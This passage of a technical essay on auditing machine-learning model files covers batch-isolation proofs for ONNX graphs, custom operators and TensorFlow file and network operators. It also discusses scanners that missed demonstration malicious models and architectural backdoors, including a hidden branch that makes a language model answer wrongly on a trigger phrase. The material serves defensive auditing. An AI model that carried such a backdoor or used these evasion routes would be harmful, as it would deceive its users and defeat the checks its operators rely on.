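Here *F* is the set of flags, *a* is the lowest user number and *b* is the highest. Weights have the neutral label (∅, +∞, −∞), because taking the minimum with +∞ or the maximum with −∞ changes nothing. Ignoring the flags, combining (1,1) with a weight gives (1,1), and combining (1,1) with (2,2) gives (1,2).

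Further steps can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so a mixed label can never turn back into a single-user one. This makes the proof reliable, because later steps can't remove a leak from the labels, but it can also cause false alarms. If a graph adds user 2's number to user 1's and later subtracts it again, the result depends only on user 1, but its label is still (1,2). Like the eBPF verifier, the checker tests a condition that is easier to check, and a pass is still trustworthy.

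### A rule for each operator

The checker needs a rule for how each operator affects labels. These rules are usually much simpler than the operators themselves, and many operators can share one:

| What the operator does | Examples | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Changes each element separately | Relu, Sin | They stay the same |
| Combines matching elements of two tensors | Add, And | The checker combines each pair |
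| Computes one element from many | ReduceMax, MatMul, Conv | The checker combines all the labels that contribute |
| Rearranges elements | Reshape, Flatten | The checker rearranges them in the same way |
| Selects or writes elements by position | Gather, Scatter | Each operator has its own rule |
| Generates random numbers | RandomNormal | The checker adds the random flag |

Operators that select by position need the most care. If the position is a constant in the file, the checker can determine which element the operator will pick. If the position is random, the checker has to assume the operator could pick any of them. It also tracks indirect influence, so if one user's data determines what happens to another's, it treats the result as depending on both.

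In the example layer, each element of `x @ W` combines 784 numbers from one row of `x` with 784 weights. The row belongs to one user and the weights are neutral, so the result belongs to that user too. Adding the bias and applying `relu` don't change this, so the layer passes.

Now suppose two users send three numbers each, and the model computes a maximum:

| | Numbers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3, 8, 5 | (1,1), (1,1), (1,1) |
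| User 2 | 2, 4, 9 | (2,2), (2,2), (2,2) |
| Maximum of each row | 8 and 9 | (1,1) and (2,2) |
| Maximum of the whole tensor | 9 | (1,2) |

Each row maximum depends on only one user's data. The overall maximum comes from user 2, but its label is (1,2) because user 1 could have sent a larger number. If the model then divides every number by the overall maximum, all six results get the label (1,2), and the checker flags the model.

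The labels in this example don't depend on the numbers, so one pass covers every possible pair of inputs, while an ordinary test covers only the inputs someone tried. Küchler and colleagues built the checker on a library that executes ONNX models, replacing the library's operators with versions that also propagate labels.

### Results on 1,680 files

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a Hugging Face group that publishes converted models. The group had 546 repositories in May 2025, and the researchers used the 519 with permissive licences. Many repositories contain several versions of a model at different numerical precisions. The researchers kept only the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions, which left 1,680 files, about a terabyte of data.

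| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved isolated | 361 | 21.5% |
| Leaks between users | 269 | 16.0% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 62.5% |

The leaks came from an ONNX operator called `DynamicQuantizeLinear`. Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers less precisely, in this case as whole numbers from 0 to 255. To choose the scale, the operator finds the smallest and largest values in the whole tensor, which includes every user's data.

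In the two-user example, the largest value is 9, so the scale has steps of 9/255. User 1's 8 becomes 227 steps, which converts back to about 8.01. If user 1 had been alone in the batch, the steps would have been 8/255 and the 8 would have stayed exactly 8. User 2 therefore changed user 1's result slightly. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be hard to exploit, which seems right, since it affects only the rounding. Choosing a separate scale for each user's data would avoid the leak.

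These leaks seem accidental, but the test shows that a common way of shrinking a model can break the separation between users without anyone noticing. The 16% isn't an estimate of how often ONNX models leak in general, because it depends partly on the decision to include 8-bit versions, which are the ones likely to use this operator.

A harmless model could be among the 1,050 files without a verdict, because a file could fail at any of several stages. It had to pass ONNX's own checker, and the researchers had to replace every variable dimension with a fixed number and determine the shape of every tensor. They also had to find out whether the model used batches and which dimension separated the users. Finally, the Batch Isolation Checker had to have a rule for every operator in the graph.

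A company checking its own model should find this easier, because its engineers know which dimension is the batch and what sizes they plan to use. Missing rules would still be a problem. Küchler and colleagues say that covering every ONNX operator is difficult because the field changes quickly.

Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a rented server with 32 virtual processors and 128 GiB of memory. That's slow compared with a pickle scanner, but a company needs to repeat the check only when the model or its configuration changes.

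### What the proof assumes

Each proof applies only to the input dimensions the checker used. A graph could behave differently at another size, so Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every variant a company deploys. A service with four batch sizes and five input lengths would need 20 runs, or up to ten hours at 30 minutes each. The checker can't handle models in which a tensor's shape depends on the data.

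The proof is also limited to the graph. It assumes that the server sends each result to the right user, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that the server keeps users' data separate when storing it between steps, as happens when language models generate text. It doesn't cover side channels, such as batch timing that reveals something about another user's request.

These are substantial assumptions for a large language model service. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, uses two programming languages and 244 dynamic libraries, and received about 7,500 code changes in a year. It presents a system that tracks users' data while the service runs, with a reported 4% loss of throughput and no observable increase in delay. A company could reasonably use this system alongside the Batch Isolation Checker, since the checker can reject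 a bad graph before any user's data reaches it.

The checker proves only that one user's input can't affect another user's output. A model can still pass if a hidden part of its graph makes it give a wrong answer whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The phrase and the wrong answer belong to the same user, so the label is (1,1).

### Hidden logic made of ordinary operators

Security researchers call a hidden part of this kind an architectural backdoor, because it is in the network's structure and not in its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys research on these backdoors. In one study it describes, researchers reset all of a network's weights and retrained it on clean data. An architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a conventional backdoor in the weights. Retraining a suspicious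 model therefore does not replace examining its graph.

According to the survey, static inspection of the graph can find obvious additions, such as an extra layer that switches part of the network on or off, a path that bypasses the normal computation, or a custom operator that the original design didn't have. Inspection is quick and needs no training data. It works best when the auditor has a trusted copy of the intended design to compare the graph against. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually has no such copy.

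Without one, it's hard to know which oddities matter. Many good networks have connections that skip layers, and these can look like a bypass. Protect AI's Guardian, a commercial scanner, labels a public ONNX file called `SoccerTwos.onnx` as containing an architectural backdoor. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that models flagged this way can be triggered, and they treat such findings as suspicious but unconfirmed. Reading the graph by hand isn't a good alternative. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, has more than 4,000 operators, and in a study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section.

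According to the survey, static inspection cannot detect backdoors that are subtle, spread across many layers or inserted during compilation. However, an auditor can find a backdoor of the last kind in the ONNX file if a compromised tool added it while exporting the model to ONNX. If a compiler adds the backdoor later, while turning the graph into machine code, the ONNX file does not contain it and analyzing that file will not reveal it.

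Static tools can catch some distributed logic, so "blind" is too strong. The Batch Isolation Checker is a static tool, and by design it catches the batch attacks that Küchler and colleagues studied, which Childress and colleagues classify as distributed logic. However an attacker spreads the logic out, one user's data has to reach another user's output. The checker's labels follow that data, so it doesn't need to recognise a suspicious pattern.

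Doing the same for wrong answers would be much harder, because isolation has a short, exact definition that applies to every model and a correct answer from a language model does not. Formal verification tools such as Marabou can prove narrower claims, for example that no tiny change to a particular image will activate a hidden branch. According to the survey, these proofs don't yet scale to large networks. They also cover only inputs very close to the chosen example, so a trigger that looks quite different could still work.

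## Custom operators: a name in the graph, code in a library

A graph of standard ONNX operators can't start a process, but adding a single custom operator might allow it to. Developers write custom operators for work that the standard set handles badly or not at all. ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions* lists libraries that such operators can call, including OpenCV for image processing and SentencePiece for splitting text into tokens. The ONNX file contains the operator's name, but the code is elsewhere, usually in a compiled library. A custom operator is thus another external call, and it limits an audit much as a call to a Python function does in a pickle file.

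### How a runtime finds the code

Each ONNX node identifies its operator with two fields, the operator's name and its domain, which is the name of the operator set it comes from. Standard operators are in a default domain with an empty name. Every other set needs its own domain, and ONNX recommends a reversed web address, such as `com.example`, to keep organizations from choosing the same one. According to the specification, each operator set should also be defined in a separate document, but no known ONNX software processes these documents. A tool therefore can't use the domain to look up what a custom operator is supposed to do.

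ONNX Runtime's *Custom operators* describes how a developer supplies the missing code:

1. The developer writes a C++ class that gives the operator's name and the number and types of its inputs and outputs.
2. The developer compiles one or more of these classes into a shared library, a `.dll` file on Windows or a `.so` file on Linux. The library must contain a function named `RegisterCustomOps`.
3. The application that will run the model registers the library. ONNX Runtime calls `RegisterCustomOps`, which adds the operators and their domain to the settings for that session.
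4. The application opens the model. ONNX Runtime matches each node's domain and name to an operator and obtains a kernel, the object that does the operator's work.
5. During a prediction, ONNX Runtime calls the kernel's `Compute` function, which reads the input tensors and fills in the outputs.

The model file has no part in the third step. The application chooses the library, so downloading an ONNX file with an unfamiliar operator isn't dangerous in itself. An unmodified copy of ONNX Runtime doesn't support the operator and should fail to load the file. The danger arises when the model comes with instructions to install a library. Installing it is as risky as installing any other program from a stranger, and checking the ONNX file can't make the library safe.

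Some operators in nonstandard domains don't need an outside library. ONNX Runtime's *Contrib ops* describes unofficial operators that are built into the runtime under Microsoft's domain, `com.microsoft`. A scanner that flagged every nonstandard domain would raise false alarms on models that use these operators.

### One graph with and without its definitions

The functions that an ONNX file defines for itself are called model-local functions. Microsoft's *Model Local Functions* has a small example that computes the distance between two lists of numbers. In simplified notation, the graph is:

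```
operator sets  standard 15, local 1
input   x : float32 [N]
input   y : float32 [N]
node    local.diff_square(x, y) -> t1
node    local.sum(t1)           -> t2
node    Sqrt(t2)                -> distance
output  distance : float32 [1]
```

The first two nodes use a domain named `local`, which isn't standard. The file also contains their definitions:

```
function  local.diff_square(x, y)
  node    Sub(x, y)    -> d
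  node    Mul(d, d)    -> result

function  local.sum(z)
  node    ReduceSum(z) -> result
```

ONNX has a tool, `inline_local_functions`, that replaces every call to a model-local function with the function's body, including calls that one function makes to another. The graph becomes:

```
node    Sub(x, y)     -> d
node    Mul(d, d)     -> t1
node    ReduceSum(t1) -> t2
node    Sqrt(t2)      -> distance
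```

If `x` is (4, 6) and `y` is (1, 2), the differences are 3 and 4, their squares add up to 25, and the distance is 5. All four nodes are standard, so an auditor can apply the same checks they would use on any other ONNX graph.

Microsoft then exports the model again without the function definitions. The three nodes and the list of operator sets stay the same, but the model can now run only if a library supplies `local.diff_square` and `local.sum`. The library's author could have put any code behind those names, however harmless they sound. In a further version, only `sum` has a definition, so the tool could expand that node but would have to leave `diff_square` as it is.

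All these versions declare the same operator sets, so an auditor can't use the declarations to tell them apart. It works better to expand every function and then list the nodes that still have a nonstandard domain.

Deploying the expanded file instead of the original also seems sensible, because a runtime may replace a model-local function with its own implementation. If the application had registered a library with an operator named `local.diff_square`, the runtime could run the library's code instead of the definition the auditor read. The expanded file doesn't contain that name, so the runtime can't make that substitution.

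### What an auditor can learn about a custom node

For a node that won't expand, the file still gives the domain, the operator's name, the version of the operator set and any attributes. It shows which values enter the node and where the outputs go. Recording the types and shapes of those values is optional for values inside the graph. An auditor can therefore tell that the model needs outside code and which nodes need it. If the only custom node splits text into tokens at the start, the rest of the graph may be standard.

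The file doesn't have to identify the library. Two libraries can implement `local.diff_square` differently, and nothing in Microsoft's example shows which one the model's author used.

Attributes can also contain much more than settings. In an example from ONNX Runtime, a node named `OpenVINO_Wrapper` stores a complete second network in its attributes, in the file format of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. The custom operator rebuilds this network in memory and runs it. Someone who recognises the format could extract the network and inspect it separately, but to an ONNX tool it is just data. The operator's declared types aren't informative either. It accepts a varying number of inputs of mixed types so that it can work with any OpenVINO model.

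Custom operators can break other rules that auditors rely on. The ONNX specification describes a model that makes predictions as stateless, so the same input should always give the same output unless the model uses random numbers. ONNX Runtime suggests wrapping a standard convolution in a custom operator that caches its inputs and outputs. Such caching is reasonable, but on a shared server, an operator that keeps data between requests could let one user's data affect another user's result. The Batch Isolation Checker couldn't exclude this possibility without a rule for that operator, and writing one would require knowing what the library does.

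The node's inputs also don't limit what the code can access. Unlike a WebAssembly module, a native library can normally open any file that the application running it can. So even if an auditor proves that a custom node receives only a photograph, the library could still use other data.

### Refusing, pinning or reviewing a library

The simplest policy is to refuse any model that still has an unknown domain after expansion. This needs no judgement about libraries and keeps the guarantee that the graph contains only known operators. It also rejects harmless models, although developers whose custom operators only combine standard ones can easily fix this by exporting them as model-local functions.

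An organization that needs custom operators can instead approve particular libraries. It could keep a list that pairs each permitted domain with a cryptographic hash of the library allowed to supply it. The hash changes if anyone alters the file, so a match shows that the library is the approved one. Alternatively, the organization could check for the vendor's digital signature, which shows that someone with the vendor's private key signed the file. Signatures take less work because a new release passes without a new entry on the list, but a bad release from the same vendor passes too. Neither method checks other libraries that the approved one loads.

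ONNX Runtime's instructions for registering a library don't include a hash or signature check, so the application has to do its own. It should do this before loading the library, because loading can run code. The source code of PyTorch's function for loading operator libraries includes a warning that their initialization code may run as soon as they enter the process.

In TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for compiling networks to run quickly on its GPUs, custom operators are called plugins. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* tells developers to treat plugin libraries with the same care as application binaries, and to load only those they built themselves or received through a trusted vendor channel.

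Hashes and signatures show where a library came from, but someone still has to decide whether its code is acceptable. If the source is available, a reviewer can read it and compile the library from it, so that the organization runs the code the reviewer read. For ONNX Runtime, the obvious places to start are `RegisterCustomOps`, the functions that create and run each kernel, and any code that runs when the library loads. If the vendor provides only a compiled library, the reviewer has to work from machine code, which is much harder than reading the Python source behind a pickle file's calls. One review can cover every model that uses the library, until the library's next release.

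### Comparable mechanisms in StableHLO, MLIR and PyTorch

StableHLO's `custom_call` works much like an ONNX custom operator. According to OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls*, the XLA compiler gets only a description of the operation when it compiles a program. The application registers the C++ function that carries it out at run time. XLA can check that the arguments have the types the function expects, but this doesn't establish what the function does with them. OpenXLA's example uses a custom call to add two arrays, though OpenXLA says developers should use ordinary operations for this. An auditor could reasonably ask a model's developer to replace a custom call of that kind.

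OpenXLA's counterpart to ONNX's model-local function is `composite`, an operation whose definition is in the same program. OpenXLA specifies that a compiler can replace a `composite` with its definition without changing what the program does, and recommends `custom_call` where that isn't possible. This rule is firmer than the one ONNX has for its functions.

MLIR, the framework for building such representations, groups operations into named dialects. If a program hasn't registered a dialect, MLIR has no rules for checking its operations. *Add a flag on the context to protect against creation of operations* (mehdi_amini, 2020) changed MLIR's verifier to reject these operations unless the user opts in. According to a comment in LLVM's source code, they usually indicate a misconfigured compiler, so the developers evidently had mistakes in mind more than attacks. Opting in is useful for a tool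 that only needs to read unfamiliar files, but the tool then has to carry some of the contents without interpreting them. As Paszke (2026) points out in a code review, MLIR stores attributes from an unknown dialect as opaque values.

PyTorch can also export a network as a graph. PyTorch's *torch.library* (2022) explains that a custom operator appears in the graph under a name such as `mylib::numpy_sin`, and that the exporter never traces into the operator's code. One documented reason to create a custom operator is to stop the exporter from tracing into a function, so an opaque node isn't a sign of malice.

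The developer of a PyTorch operator must declare which of its inputs it modifies, and PyTorch relies on this declaration when it transforms the graph. A testing tool, `opcheck`, compares the declaration with what the operator does on sample inputs. This helps developers catch their own mistakes, but `opcheck` runs the operator, so it's no use for deciding whether to run an untrusted one. If an operator is made of GPU programs in the Triton language, the developer can wrap them with `triton_op` so that the exporter can see the implementation.

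### Engine files that contain host code

TensorRT compiles a network into a file called an engine, usually for one type of GPU. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, an engine includes the model's graph, compiled GPU code and references to plugins. NVIDIA warns that anyone who loads a stranger's engine is in effect letting the stranger's native code run on both the GPU and the host computer, and states that "the file format has no sandbox".

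By default, an engine works only with the version of TensorRT that built it. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* describes an option for building engines that also work with later versions. With this option, TensorRT puts a copy of its runtime into the engine file, and this copy runs on the host computer, inside the application's process. Before loading such a file, the application must call `setEngineHostCodeAllowed(true)` to declare that it trusts the engine. It must do the same if the developer has packed plugins into the file.

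NVIDIA's warning about untrusted engines covers all of them, including ordinary ones that load with this setting off, so leaving it off doesn't make an untrusted engine safe to load. TensorRT checks an engine's version and the type of GPU it needs, but these checks prevent incompatibility, not attacks.

Plugins make a compiled engine even harder to audit because the engine may contain a plugin's code or only the name of code outside it. NVIDIA's *Extending TensorRT with Custom Layers* explains that the engine stores a plugin's name and version, and TensorRT keeps a registry of the code that creates plugins. But if a developer compiles a Python plugin ahead of time, the engine contains the whole plugin, according to NVIDIA's *Writing custom operators with TensorRT Python plugins*.

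An auditor is better off starting with the ONNX file from which TensorRT builds the engine. When TensorRT reads an ONNX file for a version-compatible engine, it can list the plugin libraries the network needs, which the ONNX file itself does not. The list can matter even if the graph has no custom operators, because TensorRT sometimes uses a plugin to implement a standard operator, such as `InstanceNormalization`.

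NVIDIA recommends that companies serving several customers build engines on a trusted machine and send them to their servers over a signed, integrity-checked connection. Someone who wants to use a stranger's model can follow the same approach by downloading the ONNX file, checking its graph and building the engine locally. If the stranger offers only a finished engine, NVIDIA advises never loading it.

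## TensorFlow SavedModel: graphs whose operators reach files and networks

Some of TensorFlow's standard operators read files, write files or send data over a network. A model in SavedModel, TensorFlow's native format, can therefore affect the computer that runs it without a custom operator or any Python code. An auditor has to check the standard operators as well as the custom ones, whereas in an ONNX graph the standard operators can be assumed only to compute.

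### A whole program in a folder

A SavedModel is a folder with up to three kinds of content:

- `saved_model.pb`, a binary file that holds the computational graph
- the variables, mostly trained weights, in the format TensorFlow uses for training checkpoints
- optional assets, which are extra files the model needs, such as a vocabulary

TensorFlow can restore the model from this folder without the code that defined it. Digregorio and colleagues explain that this makes the format useful for deployment, including in programs not written in Python. According to JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, SavedModel is now a legacy format. That is mostly true of models built with Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, which has its own newer format, but other TensorFlow models still use SavedModel.

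The layer from earlier examples that fetches its bias from disk could look like this in a SavedModel, in simplified notation:

```
input     x : float32 [N, 784]
variable  W : float32 [784, 10]
constant  name = "bias.bin"
node      ReadFile(name)    -> bytes
node      DecodeRaw(bytes)  -> b
node      MatMul(x, W)      -> t1
node      AddV2(t1, b)      -> t2
node      Relu(t2)          -> y
```

`ReadFile` returns a file's contents as a string of bytes, and `DecodeRaw` turns the bytes into numbers. In a SavedModel, the read is a node in the graph, so a tool that lists every node will find it, provided it also searches the functions that nodes can call. In ONNX, the read would happen during loading and wouldn't appear as a node.

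TensorFlow has operators that access files and networks because developers use its graphs to load training data and split computations among several computers, as well as to make predictions. TensorFlow also saves and restores weights with operators, so an ordinary SavedModel contains nodes that can write a checkpoint and read it back. Rejecting every graph that can access files would therefore rule out practically every SavedModel.

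TensorFlow's developers state in the project's security guidance that using untrusted models or graphs "is equivalent to running untrusted code". Users should assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel effectively executes arbitrary code, and should run such models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

This position also leads TensorFlow's developers to count a memory-corruption bug in an operator as a vulnerability only if a harmless, production-grade model could trigger it. An auditor therefore can't assume that even the arithmetic operators are safe with hostile inputs. ONNX's developers, by contrast, at least intend their core library to parse untrusted files.

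### What Zhu and colleagues found

Many TensorFlow functions run in Python and leave nothing in the saved model. Others are persistent, meaning their operations remain in the file and run again on the recipient's computer. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for persistent functions and used language models to classify what each could do. They identified 1,083 persistent functions, with five main capabilities.

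Some of these capabilities are hard to guess from a function's name or usual purpose. For example, a function for printing or debugging may also be able to write to a file. Zhu and colleagues used 20 of the persistent functions to build four demonstration attacks, which leaked a file, exposed a computer's IP address, executed arbitrary code and gave access to a command line. In their tests, Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

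Four attacks are enough to show that the scanners had a gap, but not to estimate how many real malicious models they would miss. ModelScan's failure is more informative than TensorFlow Hub's, because ModelScan was built to find unsafe operations in model files and supports SavedModel. TensorFlow Hub may have missed the attacks because nothing scanned them. It moved its models to Kaggle, another model-sharing site, in 2023, and Digregorio and colleagues note that Kaggle doesn't publicly document any malware scanning of users' models.

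Zhu and colleagues reported the attacks to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's developers, so current versions may do better. All four attacks have visible effects when they run. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) caught all of them by watching the models' system calls.

### Searching for operator names

The simplest static check compares the operators in the graph with a list of dangerous names. Protect AI's *ModelScan* reads a model file as bytes, without loading it, looks for signatures of unsafe code, and ranks each finding from low to critical. In the project's sample report, ModelScan flags a model that contains `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, and Protect AI advises asking the model's author what the operators are for.

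An organization that uses ModelScan as an automatic gate has to install it with the optional TensorFlow package, because the basic installation doesn't include the scanner for SavedModel. The gate also has to admit a model only when ModelScan returns exit code 0, which means the scan finished and found no problems. Code 1 means ModelScan found a problem, 2 means the scan failed, and 3 means it found no file it supports, so a gate that blocks only code 1 would admit models that ModelScan hadn't checked.

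The security company Palo Alto Networks has separate rules for different kinds of operator. One of them, *PAIT TF 301*, covers standard operators that an attacker could abuse, such as `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. Even a model that can only read files may do damage, because it can include their contents in its predictions, which an attacker may be able to see if the model runs on a public server.

Another rule, *PAIT TF 300*, covers custom operators, which are outside TensorFlow's standard set. Refusing all of them would be a partial allowlist, but it would exclude much less than the same policy does for ONNX, because TensorFlow's standard set includes `ReadFile`.

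### Checking which file the model opens

JFrog warns that many legitimate machine learning libraries use `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`, so their presence isn't enough to call a model malicious. An image classifier might take the name of a picture as its input and open the picture itself:

```
input   path : string
node    ReadFile(path)    -> bytes
node    DecodePng(bytes)  -> image
```

The first node is the same operator that fetched the bias, but here the user chooses the file. JFrog therefore recommends that the auditor extract the graph, find the file operators, and examine the path each one receives. The same method works for network operators, with addresses in place of paths.

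The edges of the graph make this possible, because an auditor can follow a path back to where it came from:

| Source of the path | Who chooses the file | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| An input to the model | Whoever calls the model | Find out who will be able to supply inputs |
| A constant in the graph | The model's author | Read the path |
| An asset | The model's author | Confirm that the file is in the model's folder |
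| A variable | Whoever wrote the checkpoint | Read the variables as well as the graph |
| A calculation | Depends on what goes into it | Trace its inputs, or refuse the model |

The first row is usually harmless on a researcher's laptop, but on a public server a customer could supply the name of a file that the company never meant to share, even if the model's author meant no harm. The fourth row is easy to overlook. TensorFlow's developers point out that if a program builds a file path from a variable, a malicious checkpoint can redirect the read or write to another file. An approval therefore has to cover the variables as well as the graph, just as approval of an ONNX model has to cover its external data files.

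JFrog's sample script for this check loads the SavedModel with TensorFlow to list its operators, even though JFrog itself says the danger arises during loading. Palo Alto Networks says the operators run when someone uses the model for a prediction. Most do, but some run during loading to do setup work, such as filling a lookup table from a vocabulary file. An auditor can avoid the problem by parsing `saved_model.pb` as data, since its binary format is documented, or by running the script in a sandbox.

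### Classifying operators by capability

Examining paths helps only if the auditor knows which operators take them. In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) propose using a language model to identify these operators by their capabilities. They define four that malware needs: reading files, writing files, sending data over a network and receiving it.

Nabeel and Starov first built an automated system to search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0. A language model directs the search with four tools. One identifies functions that persist in a saved model, another assesses whether a function can read files, write files, send data or receive data, and the other two look up TensorFlow's documentation and search the web. Nabeel and Starov publish seven examples that the system found and they verified by hand: two functions that read files, two that write them, two that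 send data and one that receives it.

Their proposed scanner is a second check for models that have already passed a conventional scanner. It extracts the graph and its metadata, then gives them to a language model with instructions to work through three steps:

1. Decide for every operator whether it could provide one of the four capabilities, considering its parameters and side effects as well as its name.
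2. Look at how these operators follow one another, since one of them alone may be harmless.
3. Judge whether the model is malicious, and explain why.

The second step is the main advance over a list of names. A graph that reads a picture and classifies it is ordinary, while one that reads a private file and sends the contents to an unknown server is not, even though both contain a file read. An auditor can tell them apart by checking whether data from the file reaches the network operator. The order of the nodes isn't enough, because neighbouring nodes may be unrelated.

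Taint analysis could answer much of that question without a language model. As in the Batch Isolation Checker, a tool could label everything that comes from a file and follow the labels through the graph. It would need rules for data that passes through a variable or a temporary file. The language model would then judge only the flows the tool found, and a person could check them.

Nabeel and Starov built two demonstration attacks around a toy linear regression model, one that steals data and one that installs malware, to show that the functions they found can do harm. They report no test of the scanner they propose, either on these models or on harmless ones, so they give no false-positive or false-negative rate. They also don't report how long a scan takes or how large a graph the language model can handle.

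DITTO, the pickle scanner that also relies on a language model, raised far more false alarms when the language model received complete traces. Nabeel and Starov's scanner would have a language model examine every operator in the graph, so it could have the same problem with large networks. Removing the operators that only do arithmetic would probably help.

Nabeel and Starov found that language models sometimes failed to write working code with the functions the two had discovered, because few people use those functions. A language model that can't use a function correctly may also misjudge what it does. It seems better to classify each operator's capabilities once per TensorFlow version, have a person check the result, and let the scanner look it up. The language model would still judge the operators' purpose, but it would use the same classification in every scan.

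### Why a complete graph doesn't settle intent

A SavedModel made of standard operators gives an auditor more information than a pickle file does. The graph includes every operation and the connections between them, and TensorFlow's source code is public, so the auditor can look up what each operator does. With enough effort, they could determine which files a model might open and where it might send data.

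The auditor would still have to decide whether the model should do this. Suppose a graph reads images from a shared folder and sends them to another computer. This is normal in a company that splits its image processing among several machines, but it could be theft if the model came from a stranger. The two graphs might differ only in the folder's name and the address, and the auditor would need to know how the company has set up its systems to interpret those.

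The developer's stated purpose for the model helps with this. A model that classifies flowers has no obvious need to write files outside its own folder. But a scanner that examines only the graph doesn't have this information, which may be why Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks both tell users to contact the model's author about a finding. The author can explain an odd operator, but a dishonest author can do that too, so the reply is useful mainly if it leads to a new version of the file without the operator.

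### A denylist or an allowlist for inference

A denylist of operators is easy to apply and doesn't flag most models, but it catches only the dangerous operators that someone has already noticed. Digregorio and colleagues (2026) argue that scanners that use such rules are reactive, and that their coverage is incomplete and hard to maintain as frameworks change. The four attacks that ModelScan missed are an example. A denylist also raises false alarms, because operators on it also have legitimate uses. JFrog says there are many such uses but doesn't give a number.

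An allowlist could instead contain only the operators a network needs for prediction, such as arithmetic, comparison and reshaping. A new or obscure operator would fail the check until someone reviewed it. The allowlist would exclude some harmless models, as ONNX's narrower operator set does.

Somebody would have to write the list, and the first version would take about 180 hours if a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 1,083 functions that Zhu and colleagues identified. For later versions, reviewers would only need to check the changes. This is a lot of work for one user but not for a company like Google or Hugging Face. The list could be much shorter than the full set of operators, because most networks use the same few kinds of calculation.

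Two groups of operators would need special treatment. Ordinary models contain operators that save and restore weights, so the tool would have to accept these where the loading program supplies the path and refuse them elsewhere. Image and audio decoders are also common, but they process complicated data and may have bugs. TensorFlow's developers consider several formats, including PNG, BMP, GIF and WAV, safe to accept from untrusted sources, and recommend a sandbox for the rest. JPEG isn't on their list of safe formats, so a strict allowlist would exclude a decoder that many image models use.

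The allowlist would also refuse the harmless classifier that opens its own pictures. Its developer could move the file read into the application and give the model the picture's contents instead of its filename. The new graph would do the same calculation without accessing the disk. For an old model that nobody maintains, the user would have to make this change or run the original in a sandbox with no network connection and only the files it needs.

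## Keras and Skops: declarative files that name Python code

Keras saves models in its own `.keras` format. Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, saves scikit-learn models as `.skops` files so that users can avoid pickle. Both formats describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for names, numbers and lists. Some names in the JSON refer to Python classes and functions, which the loader looks up and calls, so loading these files also triggers external calls.

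### From a JSON record to a Python call

A `.keras` file is a zip archive with three parts, as Kovelamudi and Chollet explain in *Save, serialize, and export models*. `config.json` describes the layers and how they connect. A second file has the weights in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, and a third has metadata such as the Keras version. In `config.json`, the record for a layer with ten outputs would look roughly like this:

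```
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"units": 10, "activation": "relu"},
  "registered_name": null
}
```

`Dense` is Keras's class for a layer that multiplies by weights and adds a bias. To rebuild the layer, Keras finds the class and passes the settings to its `from_config` method, which creates an instance. Lifted into Python, the record becomes:

```
from keras.layers import Dense
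layer = Dense(units=10, activation="relu")
```

One record therefore has about the same effect as an import and a call in a pickle file. The record is much easier to read, because an auditor can list every name with an ordinary JSON tool instead of emulating a stack machine. The loader's checks, which aren't in the file, determine what the names may refer to.

The archive doesn't include the Python code of custom layers, so a user who loads a model with one has to supply the class, by registering it with Keras or passing it to the loading function. As with a custom operator in ONNX, the risk then depends mostly on where the user got the code.

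Lambda layers are an exception. They let a developer use a short function as a layer without writing a class. For example, `Lambda(lambda x: x / 255)` scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. Keras saves the function in the archive as bytecode, the compiled form that Python's interpreter executes. This bytecode can do anything Python can, and it may run while Keras is rebuilding the model.

Keras 2.13, released in 2023, added a `safe_mode` setting that stops Keras from rebuilding such functions. It is on by default. TensorFlow's documentation describes it as disallowing "unsafe lambda deserialization" and says that it applies only to the newer Keras format, so it covers much less than its name suggests. It also blocks the harmless division by 255, so a user who needs that model has to turn the protection off or ask the developer to replace the function with a class. In a 2024 vulnerability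 note, Havrilla, Householder and colleagues suggest that frameworks could instead permit only a safe subset of the language. A subset limited to arithmetic would allow this example, but somebody would have to build and maintain the checker.

### The user's review in Skops

A `.skops` file is also a zip archive. Its `schema.json` describes the model as a tree. Each node contains an object's class, its module, and the part of Skops that should rebuild it. Skops has no equivalent of a Lambda layer because it can't save arbitrary Python functions.

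Before loading a file, the user calls `get_untrusted_types`, which lists the types in the file that aren't on Skops's default allowlist. The user reviews them and passes the acceptable ones to `load`, which stops if the file contains any type that is neither on the default allowlist nor approved by the user.

The Skops documentation demonstrates this with a model from XGBoost, a library that combines many decision trees, inside a scikit-learn tool that searches for good settings. The list has three entries: two XGBoost classes and an internal scikit-learn scoring function. All three are safe, according to the documentation, and the example passes the whole list to `load`. A user in a hurry can copy those lines and approve every entry on the list for any file. In version 0.10, Skops's developers removed an option that trusted everything, and they warn against approving the list automatically,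 but users can still do so with one more line of code than before.

Even a careful user may not know what `xgboost.core.Booster` does when Skops creates one. Skops's developers don't audit the outside libraries they support, so the user has to trust each library too. In older documentation, the developers warned that the feature was under heavy development and might have security issues. They now consider the loader ready for production but still tell users to load only files from sources they trust.

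### Five frameworks and five hubs

Digregorio and colleagues examined the saving methods that five popular frameworks recommend in their documentation. They classified each method by whether it claims or provides some security:

| Framework | Methods with some protection | Methods without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.keras` with `safe_mode` on; weights only | `.keras` with `safe_mode` off; older HDF5 models |
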